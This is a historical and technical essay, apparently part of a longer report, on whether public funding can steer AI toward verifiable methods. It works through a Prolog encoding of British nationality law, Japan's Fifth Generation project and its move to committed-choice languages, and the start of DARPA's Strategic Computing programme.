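# Can public funding steer AI toward more verifiable methods? The state AI programmes of the 1980s and the bets of the 2020s

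## What it means to fund an AI paradigm, and what makes one verifiable

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community each started a large public programme in advanced computing and put part of the money into artificial intelligence. Much of that decade's AI ran on hand-written rules. Researchers built expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. They also used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. A person could read the rules and follow the reasoning. The neural networks that later came to dominate AI learn their behaviour from training data instead, and nobody writes down the rules behind their answers. In the 2020s public funders have again begun to pay for AI that is easier to check.

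A government that has money for ten years and wants AI whose behaviour it can check could fund research on checking the dominant kind of AI, or it could back a different kind. The second choice means funding a paradigm, which is a shared basic way of building AI systems, with its own languages, hardware, skills and measures of success. A rival paradigm needs all of these at once, because a better inference method is of little use if no fast machine runs it and few graduates can program it.

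The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the American programme, explain that economists borrowed it to describe how engineers in a field share an understanding of the state of the art and push it along a common path, until the market settles on one option at the expense of others. Their example is the computer itself. In the 1950s, digital machines with the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches its instructions and data from one memory, became standard. Designs modelled on the brain's neurons then had to compete against decades of accumulated experience. In this state, called lock-in, a technology keeps its lead because so many people already use it, whatever its merits. A government that backs a rival has to pay both for the new method and for catching up.

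### What a proof can cover

A system is verifiable when a proof, or an equally decisive test, can settle whether the system or its outputs have a stated property. The property comes from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A system is interpretable when a person can follow how its internal parts produce its outputs. Neither quality guarantees the other. Someone may understand every line of a small program but have no specification to check it against. And a neural network can output a mathematical proof that a small separate program checks line by line, even though nobody can follow how the network found it.

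"Verified" can also mean very different amounts of work. For a program that decides who is a British citizen, verifying the whole system means proving that, for every possible person, it returns the answer its specification requires. Verifying one property means proving something narrower about all cases, such as that the program never grants citizenship by birth to someone born before the law came into force. Verifying a single output means proving that the answer about one named person is correct, which is usually far easier but doesn't prove that the program is right about anyone else. A funder who asks for "verifiable AI" without saying which kind they want may get only verification of single outputs.

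### Peter's citizenship, step by step

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes such a citizenship program. The group, at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of Britain's 1981 nationality law into rules for Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. A public body, the Science and Engineering Research Council, supported the work. The group chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, still free of case law.

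Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom once the Act is in force is a citizen if, at the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. As a rule, slightly simplified, this becomes:

> X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1) if:
> - X was born in the UK;
> - X was born on D;
> - D is on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect; and
> - X has a qualifying parent on D.

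Another rule defines a qualifying parent as a mother or father who is a citizen, or settled in the UK, on that date. Prolog works backwards through such rules. To establish a conclusion, it tries to establish each condition, which may depend on another rule with its own conditions, until it reaches plain facts. If a fact is missing, an additional program, APES, prompts the user for it.

Sergot and colleagues printed part of a session about a boy named Peter. Is he a British citizen on 16 January 1984? With their rule for section 11(1) filled in, which covers people who already held the older form of citizenship, the derivation runs as follows:

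1. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 (user's answer).
2. That date falls after 1 January 1983 (calculation).
3. William is Peter's father (user's answer).
4. William is therefore a parent of Peter (rule: a father is a parent).
5. On 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right of abode (user's answers).
6. William therefore became a British citizen on 1 January 1983 (section 11(1), with no exception shown).
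7. William was alive on 3 May 1983, and nothing shows that he had lost his citizenship, so he was a citizen that day (user's answer and the rule on keeping citizenship).
8. Peter therefore had a qualifying parent at birth (steps 4 and 7).
9. Peter therefore acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983 (section 1(1), from steps 1, 2 and 8).
10. Peter is alive and has neither renounced citizenship nor lost it by official order (user's answers).
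11. Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 (steps 9 and 10).

This is a proof trace, in which each line is either a fact with a known origin or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines. The user can inspect it during the session. When the screen shows a question about Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the rules that make the answer relevant. After the verdict, the user can type "how" to see the rule behind it and the conditions that were met, then open each condition in turn.

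A neural network trained on thousands of past citizenship decisions might also class Peter as a citizen. Engineers encode the facts about him as numbers. In each layer, the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The final layer produces a score, say 0.98. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted these weights to reduce the errors on past cases. An engineer can log every multiplication and replay it exactly, but no line in that log need correspond to "William is a parent of Peter", and no line follows from another by a rule of nationality law. The log therefore shows how the network calculated 0.98 without establishing that Peter is a citizen under the Act.

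The difference matters when the facts change. Anyone reading the trace can see that if William had been neither a citizen nor settled in the country, step 8 would need a qualifying mother. With the network, the obvious way to find the effect of that change is to run the altered case and look at the score. A language model can also write a fluent paragraph that cites section 1(1), but that paragraph is another output and may not match the computation that led to the verdict.

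*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) is a briefing on a new American defence programme that defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. It draws the same contrast in general terms. Logical rules offer high assurance but apply narrowly, and the computation can become unmanageable as the logic grows more expressive. Machine learning applies broadly and handles ordinary language well, but it offers weak assurance and makes frequent errors.

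Nationality law shows the logical side at its best, because legislators have already written down the rules. The builders of an ordinary expert system must first get the knowledge from a specialist, a problem that Sergot and colleagues acknowledged their project almost entirely escaped. The approach is still used where rules are already written down. In *Logical English for Law*, Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues (2023) present a restricted form of English that a computer translates into Prolog, and the computer translates answers and explanations back. They apply it to Italian citizenship law and the US tax code.

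### Where the proof stops

The trace shows that the conclusion follows from the rules and the facts, but either could still be wrong. The program treats William as Peter's father because a user typed his name. Whether William had the right of abode depends on an earlier immigration statute, but the program accepts the user's "yes" without examining that legal question. The Act also leaves phrases such as "good character" undefined. Sergot and colleagues handled these by assuming that the condition held and attaching it to the answer: Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character.

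The rules caused more trouble. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote them in two months without expert legal help, and later parts of the Act kept forcing changes to the translation of earlier ones. For example, section 50 counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, but section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. The rules therefore had to include the date when someone became a parent, and every rule that mentioned a parent had to change.

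The rule on abandoned babies led to a subtler error. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as a citizen unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog, however, treats a statement as false whenever it fails to prove it. Under the obvious translation, Prolog could not prove that a baby's unknown parents qualified, so it treated this as showing that they did not, and the baby got no citizenship. This is the opposite of what the Act was meant to do, but a proof checker would have passed it because each step follows correctly from the rules as written. The group found the mistake by considering the law's purpose, and then rewrote the rule.

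Sergot and colleagues compared their position with that of mathematicians, who can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. The verification projects of the 2020s face the same gap between a specification and the world it is supposed to describe. Sergot and colleagues' proofs were also mostly about single outputs. They derived only a few general consequences of the British Nationality Act, because the theorem provers of the time worked best on individual cases.

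### The means a state has

Grants are the most familiar way to steer research and the easiest to stop. They change what people work on, but they do not oblige anybody to use the result. A state can go further and set up its own institute, which concentrates staff and equipment on one design and makes it harder to change course. It can also provide computing time, which matters most for methods that work only at scale, or sponsor shared tests on which rival teams compare their systems. The scoring of these tests also influences research, because a team gains nothing by supplying a proof if only accuracy earns points.

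All of these act on the people who develop a technology, whereas demand-side measures act on its users through purchases, standards and legal duties. A ministry can refuse to buy a control system that lacks a proof of some safety property. A standards body can write the same requirement into an industry's standards, and a legislature can make it a condition of sale.

Several such influences shaped American computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that federal agencies bought large amounts of hardware and software from the beginning, and that antitrust action encouraged independent software firms from the late 1960s, though no official had set out to favour a particular programming method. Government purchasing also has limits. Thinking Machines, a company closely tied to Strategic Computing, went bankrupt even though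 about 90 per cent of its parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors.

Britain mostly did without demand-side measures. Georghiou (2018), who helped write the official evaluation of the Alvey Programme, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that the Thatcher government disliked anything close to the market. It therefore confined Alvey to pre-competitive research, which rival firms share before each develops its own products. Little public effort went into involving users, training people or finding patient investors. If Georghiou is right that this held Alvey back, its disappointing commercial results are evidence against the way the government supported the technologies at least as much as against the technologies themselves.

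### Four programmes, and one question to put to them

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Main methods | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992, or 1995 by one account | About ¥54 billion | Logic programming on purpose-built parallel computers | Trade ministry, with a central institute, ICOT |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion in extra spending | Chips, parallel computers and AI software, including expert systems | DARPA, the defence research agency, funding universities and firms |
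| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million | Knowledge-based systems, software engineering, chips, human–computer interfaces | A directorate funding joint projects by firms and universities |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984–1998, after a pilot in 1983 | 750 million ECU for the first phase; roughly 1,300 to 2,100 million for each later one | Microelectronics, software, knowledge processing, office and factory systems | European Commission, through open calls for cross-border projects |

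The budgets cover different things. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the Japanese investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million at the exchange rate of the time. The American programme's $1 billion was in addition to DARPA's other spending on computer research. Alvey's total includes £150 million from industry, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986), whereas the ESPRIT figures cover only the Community's share, which participants were to match in the first phase. *From ESPRIT to H2020* (Duarte, 2015) gives somewhat higher sums for ESPRIT's last two phases than the Council's original decisions did. Most accounts say the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, but *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) gives March 1995.

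Not all of this money was for AI, let alone for AI that people could check. By Duarte's figures, advanced information processing, the part of ESPRIT concerned with knowledge processing, received 22 per cent of the first phase's project money, slightly less than microelectronics.

The more a programme's founders chose a method because people could verify its results, the more useful its history is as evidence of whether public funding can steer AI toward such methods. If verifiability was a by-product of a method they wanted for other reasons, the later decline of inspectable AI is weak evidence that a deliberate attempt would fail. Signs of a deliberate choice would include a founding plan that named correctness as a goal, money for proof tools, or a manager who accepted a slower system because people could check its answers.

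The programmes' stated aims were mostly about capability and industrial strength, not verifiability. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* presents logical inference as the core of future "knowledge information processing", to be combined with parallel computing. Strategic Computing sought machine intelligence. Alvey was a response to Japan, and CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists industrial competitiveness, cooperation and common standards among ESPRIT's purposes. The case that anyone in the 1980s set out to fund checkable AI therefore has to rest on the details of what each programme funded.

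## Japan's Fifth Generation project: logic programming and machines built for it, 1979–1995

Of the four governments, Japan's tied its programme most closely to a single method, and it took three years to choose it. In 1979 a public computing body, the Japan Information Processing Development Center, set up a research committee for the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), with members from universities, companies and government laboratories. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduced an account of its work by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders. About a hundred people took part, in well over a hundred meetings. They discussed five kinds of technology:

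- computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge;
- systems for very large databases and knowledge bases;
- high-performance workstations;
- distributed computers that divide functions among themselves;
- supercomputers for scientific calculation.

The members asked whether each option would be an original Japanese contribution, matter in future, meet a need in society and fit government policy. Furukawa's list of criteria does not include whether anyone could check the results. By the end of 1980 the committee had chosen to combine the first two options in a parallel computer that would draw inferences from knowledge bases, with a logic programming language as the layer between hardware and software.

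MITI wanted the project to be original, to refute the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge without adding any of its own. Furukawa said the purpose of national computer projects had changed from catching up with foreign technology to contributing to science, which involved risks. The project's programming language, Prolog, came from Europe. According to a San José State University web page on the project, the Japanese chose it over LISP, the language of American AI researchers. The new part would be a whole computer designed around logic, from the circuits up.

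### Why logic

Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the committee and edited the volume that presented its plans abroad. The main advocate for logic was Kazuhiro Fuchi, who later directed the research centre of ICOT, the institute MITI founded for the project in 1982. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel talked with Fuchi at a conference in Tokyo in August 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) recalled that they already shared a vision of logic as a uniform approach to programming, problem solving and knowledge engineering.

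Logic programming was attractive because one notation could serve several fields. A database record such as "William is Peter's father" is a fact in logic, and a query is a statement for the computer to prove. An expert system's rules are already "if" statements. A specification written as logical rules can sometimes run as a program. The order of the conditions in a rule doesn't affect its logical meaning, so different processors can in principle work on different conditions at once. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski (1984) welcomed the Japanese choice for these reasons, naming AI, databases, software specification and parallel hardware.

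Software specification is the item on that list closest to provability, and it was a minor one. The committee proposed a prototype with about a thousand processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. As Furukawa summarised them, the committee's proposals set targets for size and speed but none for correctness. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) recommended logic programming to translation researchers because it suited natural language processing.

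Logic programming has its roots in automated theorem proving, as *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* explains, so the project's method already involved proof. ICOT also researched theorem proving and program transformation. But when Bibel visited in early 1990, as the institute was finalising its plans for the last stage, he still saw a need to urge the planners to emphasise theorem proving as an application.

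### Resolution, and machines to run it

Logic programs consist of Horn clauses. A Horn clause has one conclusion and any number of conditions, and a clause with no conditions is a fact. In Prolog the symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". With the nationality rules cut down to parents who are citizens, the rule about parents from the British citizenship program becomes two clauses:

```
qualifies(Child) :- mother(Child, P), citizen(P).
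qualifies(Child) :- father(Child, P), citizen(P).
```

The computer runs them by resolution, a proof method that the logician Alan Robinson published in 1965. To prove `qualifies(peter)` with the second clause, it matches the goal to the clause's conclusion, which sets `Child` to `peter`. It then replaces the goal with the clause's two conditions, `father(peter, P)` and `citizen(P)`. The stored fact `father(peter, william)` satisfies the first condition and sets `P` to `william`. That leaves `citizen(william)`, which is also a stored fact, so the proof is complete. Formally this is proof by contradiction, because the computer assumes that the goal is false and resolves that assumption against the clauses until it reaches a contradiction.

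Each match and replacement counts as one logical inference, so this short proof takes three. The project measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. According to Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best Prolog performance at the time of the announcement was 40,000 LIPS.

ICOT worked in three stages, and Furukawa gave the spending for each:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Spending | Main work |
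|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | About ¥8 billion | Basic technology, mostly for sequential inference |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | About ¥22 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems, and the move to parallel inference |
| Final | 1989–1992 | About ¥25 billion | The full parallel prototype, its software and applications |

MITI paid these budgets in full. The first machine was a workstation called the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI. Its designers built it to run an extended Prolog and wrote its operating system in the same language. Later they linked several PSI processors into a Multi-PSI, then built five versions of the Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM. The first PSI's processor filled more than ten circuit boards, while each PIM processor fitted on one.

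About 100 young engineers worked on the project, according to Ishikawa. Most came on three-year assignments from participating companies, and Warren understood that ICOT could not choose most of them. Eight manufacturers sent people to the project's final evaluation: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi, NEC, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba.

### What committed choice gave up

Furukawa called Prolog's lack of concurrency a "serious problem", because the language could not describe activities that run at the same time and exchange messages. Prolog works by backtracking, which means trying one clause and, if that fails, undoing everything since the choice and trying the next. If Peter's mother, Anna, is not a citizen, Prolog tries the first clause, finds Anna, fails to show that she is a citizen, backtracks, tries the second clause and succeeds with William.

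On one processor, backtracking is simple bookkeeping. On hundreds, a processor may already have sent a tentative result to others, which have used it in their own work. To backtrack, the machine must either find and undo all of that work or keep a separate set of results for every choice still open. An operating system has a further difficulty, because it cannot undo an action such as printing a page.

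Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, at Imperial College London, had run into this problem before the project began. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, recalled that they could not see how to run their version of Prolog efficiently on several processors. In 1980 they borrowed a solution from Tony Hoare's notation for communicating processes. Each clause gets a guard, a test written before a vertical bar. The computer may test the guards of several clauses at once. As soon as one guard succeeds, the computer commits to that clause and permanently discards the others.

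With guards, the citizenship rule might look like this:

```
qualifies(Child) :- mother(Child, P) | citizen(P).
qualifies(Child) :- father(Child, P) | citizen(P).
```

These clauses state the same law as before if the bar is read as "and", but they no longer produce the same answers. Peter's mother and father are both known, so both guards succeed and the computer may commit to either clause. If it commits to the first, it fails to show that Anna is a citizen and stops without checking William, even though the rules and facts together imply that Peter qualifies.

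To get the right answer, the programmer has to write a different program:

```
qualifies(Child, Answer) :- true |
    check_mother(Child, A),
    check_father(Child, B),
    either(A, B, Answer).

either(yes, _, Answer) :- true | Answer = yes.
either(_, yes, Answer) :- true | Answer = yes.
either(no, no, Answer) :- true | Answer = no.
```

The guard `true` means there is nothing to test, and the underscore stands for any value, even one that has not arrived yet. Separate processors can now check the two parents while `either` waits, and `either` can return `yes` as soon as one check does. If both checks return `yes`, it doesn't matter which of the first two clauses the computer commits to, because both give `yes`, and no processor ever has to undo any work.

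Committed choice gives up part of the program's logical reading. A successful run still yields a conclusion that follows from the clauses, but a failed run no longer shows that no proof exists, because the computer may have discarded the path that led to one. If the program treated failure as falsehood, as Prolog does, it would wrongly conclude that Peter is not a citizen. The repaired program avoids this error, but its reader has to follow messages between processes as well as a statement of the law.

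ICOT changed languages early. Clark and Gregory visited in 1983, at the same time as Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who had extended their idea in his language Concurrent Prolog. Clark believed the three of them helped convince Furukawa and his colleagues to make the change, though Furukawa had considered a language of this kind before the project started. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which became the core of KL1, the language of the parallel machines. Furukawa thought GHC was the most important achievement for the project's success. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes the same step as a language shift when the project combined parallelism with logic programming.

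Warren, a leading builder of Prolog systems at the University of Bristol, thought it was a mistake to build everything around committed choice. He wrote that a Prolog program expresses a view of the problem as well as a way of solving it, whereas the concurrent style "provides no declarative view of the problem" and at best describes an algorithm. KL1 also had no built-in search for solutions, so programmers had to write their own. Warren preferred to have the system find the parallelism in ordinary logic programs automatically, and his group was building a system, Andorra-I, that did this.

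Clark replied to criticism of this kind that in 1983 no other logic language could both run efficiently on many processors and express an operating system. More declarative languages could run on top of KL1. By 1992, with hindsight, he agreed with Warren that something like Andorra would make a better starting point. KL1 did improve reliability in one respect. Its processes wait until their data arrive, and Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, credited the language with helping programmers avoid synchronisation errors, which are among the hardest bugs to find in parallel programs.

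The American computer scientist Carl Hewitt drew a broader conclusion from concurrency. In *Middle History of Logic Programming*, Hewitt (2009) rejected Kowalski's view that computation could be subsumed by deduction, because the order in which concurrent messages arrive does not follow from any premises. His argument has a limited scope, since people can still prove that a concurrent program gives the right answer whatever the order. But it does count against Fuchi's hope that logic would serve as a uniform basis for everything a computer does.

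ICOT's change of language is its most telling decision for the question of whether public money can favour checkable AI. The plan's goals included parallel speed and an operating system, and ICOT's researchers gave up some of a program's logical meaning to get them, rather than accept a slower machine to preserve all of that meaning.

### What the machines did

By 1992 ICOT had a parallel machine that ran at more than 100 million LIPS. That speed met the lower end of the committee's target and was at least 2,500 times Warren's figure for the start of the project, though Warren noted that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog. The machines' operating system, PIMOS, was written in about 133,000 lines of KL1. Bibel took it as proof that logic is suited to software that must keep track of a changing state, contrary to what many computer scientists had thought.

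One of the applications ICOT demonstrated was HELIC-II, a legal reasoning system with two parts that exchanged results. One part applied the articles of a statute as rules, much as the British citizenship program had. The other compared a new case with earlier judgments to decide whether a legal concept fitted the facts. The British group had left terms such as "good character" as assumptions for the user to settle, while ICOT tried to make HELIC-II reason about such terms. Comparing cases also made the answers harder to check, because a similarity between two cases supports a conclusion less strongly than a rule does.

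The clearest success came in pure mathematics, from the Model Generation Theorem Prover, or MGTP. It worked on quasigroups, which are square tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. *prob003*, a problem description by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, includes this one:

| * | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
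| **3** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Here a\*b means the entry in row a and column b, so 2\*1 is 4. Mathematicians ask which sizes of table can also obey some extra law. One such law, QG5, requires that ((b\*a)\*b)\*b = a for every choice of a and b. The table above breaks this law when a = 1 and b = 2, because the result should be 1, but 2\*1 = 4, 4\*2 = 3 and 3\*2 = 4.

MGTP starts from the given facts about the table and applies every rule whose conditions hold. Where a rule leaves several possibilities, such as a cell that must hold 1, 2 or 3, it opens a branch for each. It closes a branch when it finds a contradiction. If a branch fills the whole table, such a table exists, and if every branch closes, none does. Because the branches are independent, hundreds of processors can search them at once. Stickel reported that a PIM with 256 processors solved one open problem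 in three hours, and that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. Three hours on 256 processors is 768 processor-hours, or 32 days, so dividing the work added almost no overhead.

Fujita, Slaney and Bennett (1993) reported on seven such problems, several of them previously open, in *Automatic Generation of Some Results in Finite Algebra*. Walsh lists the questions that MGTP and a handful of other programs settled between them. One result was that no QG5 table of size 10 or 14 exists. McRobbie, whose Australian colleagues worked on the problems with ICOT, said in *Report on ANU/ICOT Cooperation* that MGTP had passed "the hardest test of all".

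Anyone can check a table that a program finds by testing it against the law as above, but when the program reports that no table exists, the reader has to trust that it missed no branch. Slaney, Fujita and Stickel (1995), in *Automated reasoning and exhaustive search*, dealt with this by running three different programs on the problems and comparing the results. All three programs solved open questions, but one of them, FINDER, was written in ordinary C. The results are therefore good evidence for automated reasoning and weaker evidence that the work needed KL1 or a PIM.

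### The evaluators of 1992

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992 and held a closed workshop there on 3 June to evaluate the project. Fuchi chaired the workshop, and ten foreign researchers had ten minutes each. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the overseas guests as scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. In the preface to the proceedings, Uchida and Fuchi confirmed that they had invited researchers who had collaborated with ICOT.

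Several of the evaluators were open about their possible bias. Clark admitted to a "vested interest" as a co-inventor of committed choice, and said he owed the timing of his professorship to the project, which had stirred excitement about logic programming. Shapiro, another speaker, had designed one of the languages that led to GHC. Bibel granted that readers might think him biased and asked what was wrong with sharing a vision in science. By contrast, Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, had never dealt with ICOT before, but this was not his field, so he left others to judge the scientific results.

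Bibel called the project "an outstanding success", and Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ranked ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world". Tärnlund set aside the larger public vision and measured the project against Fuchi's practical research plan. Bibel judged it by the difference it had made to science and the research community. He wrote that by an economist's standard it would count as a total failure, since its economic impact was probably close to zero, though he expected that to change in time.

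Bibel also claimed that logic speeds up software production "by orders of magnitude" and makes the result reliable. He cited the amount of software ICOT had written in two and a half years and the large systems that ran without trouble in the demonstrations. This evidence is much weaker than a proof that PIMOS met a specification, and he had no comparison with a similar team using a conventional language. Clark believed that ICOT's claims for KL1 were true but told his hosts that outsiders still considered them unproven. McRobbie also reported that ICOT was regularly criticised for seldom comparing its work with other people's.

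Even the project's friends criticised its hardware, which makes their criticism more convincing than their praise. Warren found that advanced commercial processors already equalled the PSI machines. Clark pointed out that new Prolog compilers gave comparable speed on $5,000 workstations, and asked whether ICOT had needed to build five PIMs. According to Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, most foreign researchers who summed up the project called its vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware its main failure. Bibel disagreed because he thought special machines would eventually prove crucial for logic, but he conceded that general-purpose ones were improving fast enough to make up for the difference.

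In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992), of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, concluded that a whole useful computing system could be built on logic programming. He did not find such systems so much easier to use that people would switch to them immediately, or that special hardware made knowledge-based systems faster. He thought that only Japan had been willing to pay to find out, and that a negative result in basic research is not a failure. He also suspected that nobody had been clear about whether the project was basic research or product development.

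The evaluators also disagreed with ICOT about how much freedom its researchers had. ICOT's own outline, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, describes a programme in which detailed plans for each stage would be drawn up at the end of the previous one, based on its results. Warren saw a programme whose length, milestones and hardware were fixed in advance, an approach he considered more suitable for industrial development. Both accounts are partly right, since ICOT replaced its language within a few years but kept building special machines to the end.

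### How it ended

MITI planned the main project for ten years, added an eleventh so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the full system, and closed it in March 1993 rather than cancelling it early. By then the press had turned against the project. Bibel attributed this to exaggerated expectations, which the early publicity and some of the scientists had encouraged. Robinson, the inventor of resolution, opened a lecture published as Robinson (1983), in *Logic Programming*, by apologising that he could not speak Japanese and hoping that next time a Fifth Generation computer would help him.

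The manufacturers were not eager to adopt the project's results. Gallaire, who had run a similar institute for three European computer companies, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never expected the whole grand plan to succeed, but had expected to see some of the technology in use. He found little of it outside the project and no direct effect on the Japanese companies' own computers, which disappointed him because those companies had supplied people and worked as subcontractors. He could not tell from a distance whether ICOT had tried hard enough to win their support. Stickel thought that the engineers might bring logic programming back to their firms, but that industry strongly resisted new ways of programming, often for reasons that had little to do with technical merit.

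Fuchi had never promised quick returns. In an interview with Creative Computing (1984), he said that companies could look after short-term benefits themselves, and that the project's real impact would be on personal computers. But cheap general-purpose machines improved so quickly that there was no longer a reason to buy the project's machines.

At the 1992 conference ICOT announced that it would give its software away, in keeping with MITI's wish to contribute to world science. But most of the software needed a PSI or a PIM, and few people outside the project had either. A version of KL1 for ordinary UNIX computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow for large programs. From April 1993 a two-year follow-on project therefore moved KL1 and PIMOS to standard machines. ICOT's aim was to fuse its technology "into existing computer technology". The follow-on project's best-known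 product, KLIC, translates KL1 programs into C. The follow-on ended in March 1995, so some accounts give 1995 as the Fifth Generation project's last year.

By then MITI had a new ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which began in 1992. It dealt with incomplete, noisy or ambiguous information, such as images, speech and gestures, and its researchers turned to neural networks and statistical learning, along with massively parallel and optical hardware. Such information had always been awkward for logic programming, because somebody must first put the facts into symbols. Stevens wondered whether the new programme was a step away from risk, but said he did not know. The programme certainly moved away from reasoning that people can inspect. MITI had gained that quality as a by-product of choosing logic for other reasons, and it had no target for checkability that might have held it back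 when its interest moved to problems that suited logic badly.

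## DARPA's Strategic Computing: machine intelligence for military tasks, 1983–1993

Unlike Japan's planners, who chose a method and then looked for uses for it, DARPA, the American defence research agency, started with the uses, at least on paper. It picked three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Its managers then had to find methods to make them work.

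DARPA's managers argued for the programme in their plan of 28 October 1983 by citing a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. The radar tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same model, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming near the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Troops in the field could not change the software, and even an urgent effort by programmers at home took several days.

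The planners concluded that fixed logic could not cope with surprises and that the military needed machines that could adapt. A specialist in formal methods would have asked what the radar should do when a group splits, and whether anyone could prove that it did so. But the designers had not foreseen this tactic, so they would probably have left it out of the specification too. Still, DARPA began by treating inflexible logic as the problem and showed no comparable concern about whether people could check an adaptive machine.

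The planners arranged the work in five layers, each of which would support the one above. Roland and Shiman give the share that each received of the $49.1 million DARPA spent in the first year:

| Layer, from the top | What DARPA planned to fund | Share of 1984 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Military applications | Autonomous vehicle (Army), pilot's associate (Air Force), battle management (Navy) | 14.7% |
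| Intelligent functions | Vision, speech, natural language, expert systems | 13.0% |
| Computer architectures | Parallel machines for signals, symbols and general use | 19.1% |
| Microelectronics | Chips in silicon and in gallium arsenide, a faster material | 29.8% |
| Infrastructure | Networks, research computers, chip-making services | 23.4% |

AI got the smallest share at first because the lower layers already had projects that could absorb the money. The planners expected the whole programme to cost about $600 million in its first five years.

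### Kahn's technology and Cooper's applications

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's protocols, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed to spend between $648 million and $730 million on them over six years, mostly without tying the work to a particular use. Kahn liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the American West before they crossed it.

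Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space centre and doubted that Congress would pay for a "technology base". He wanted specific products, with dates and milestones. He thought a hard application would advance the technology, because engineers who needed a vehicle to see would demand better vision software, which would need faster computers. Kahn expected progress to start with better chips, which would lead to better machines and then to uses nobody had yet imagined.

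In 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist new to the agency, rewrite the proposal around applications. Kahn then supplied the timelines Cooper wanted, on condition that the document named no author. The published plan contains both Kahn's pyramid of layers and Cooper's schedule of milestones, and Roland and Shiman consider the two incompatible. For example, engineers who had to demonstrate a vehicle in the programme's early years could not wait for symbolic processors due in 1990.

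Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA win the money for Strategic Computing. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, argued in a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to dominate AI, a technology invented in the United States. He also alarmed a House committee about the Japanese challenge. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend substantially more. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path, but they used the argument anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

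### How managers picked methods

DARPA's programme managers each controlled several million dollars and relied heavily on personal judgment. The agency had nothing like the Japanese committee that took three years to settle on logic. In 1981 DARPA had 147 staff, about half of them programme managers, and a budget of $576 million. In computing, it had long favoured a few laboratories, above all those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. A manager might telephone a researcher and agree on a project before anyone had written a proposal.

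Cooper and new procurement laws brought more open competition in 1984, but existing relationships with DARPA still mattered. A call for computer designs attracted 92 responses. One led to a contract that year with a newcomer, Thinking Machines, while the other five contracts went to projects DARPA already knew well.

Stephen Squires, who managed the computer designs, did not try to guess which kind of parallel machine would win. He paid for several at once:

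- The Butterfly, from the company BBN, had up to 128 powerful processors sharing one memory.
- Warp, from Carnegie Mellon, passed data down a line of processors, as a car factory passes cars down an assembly line.
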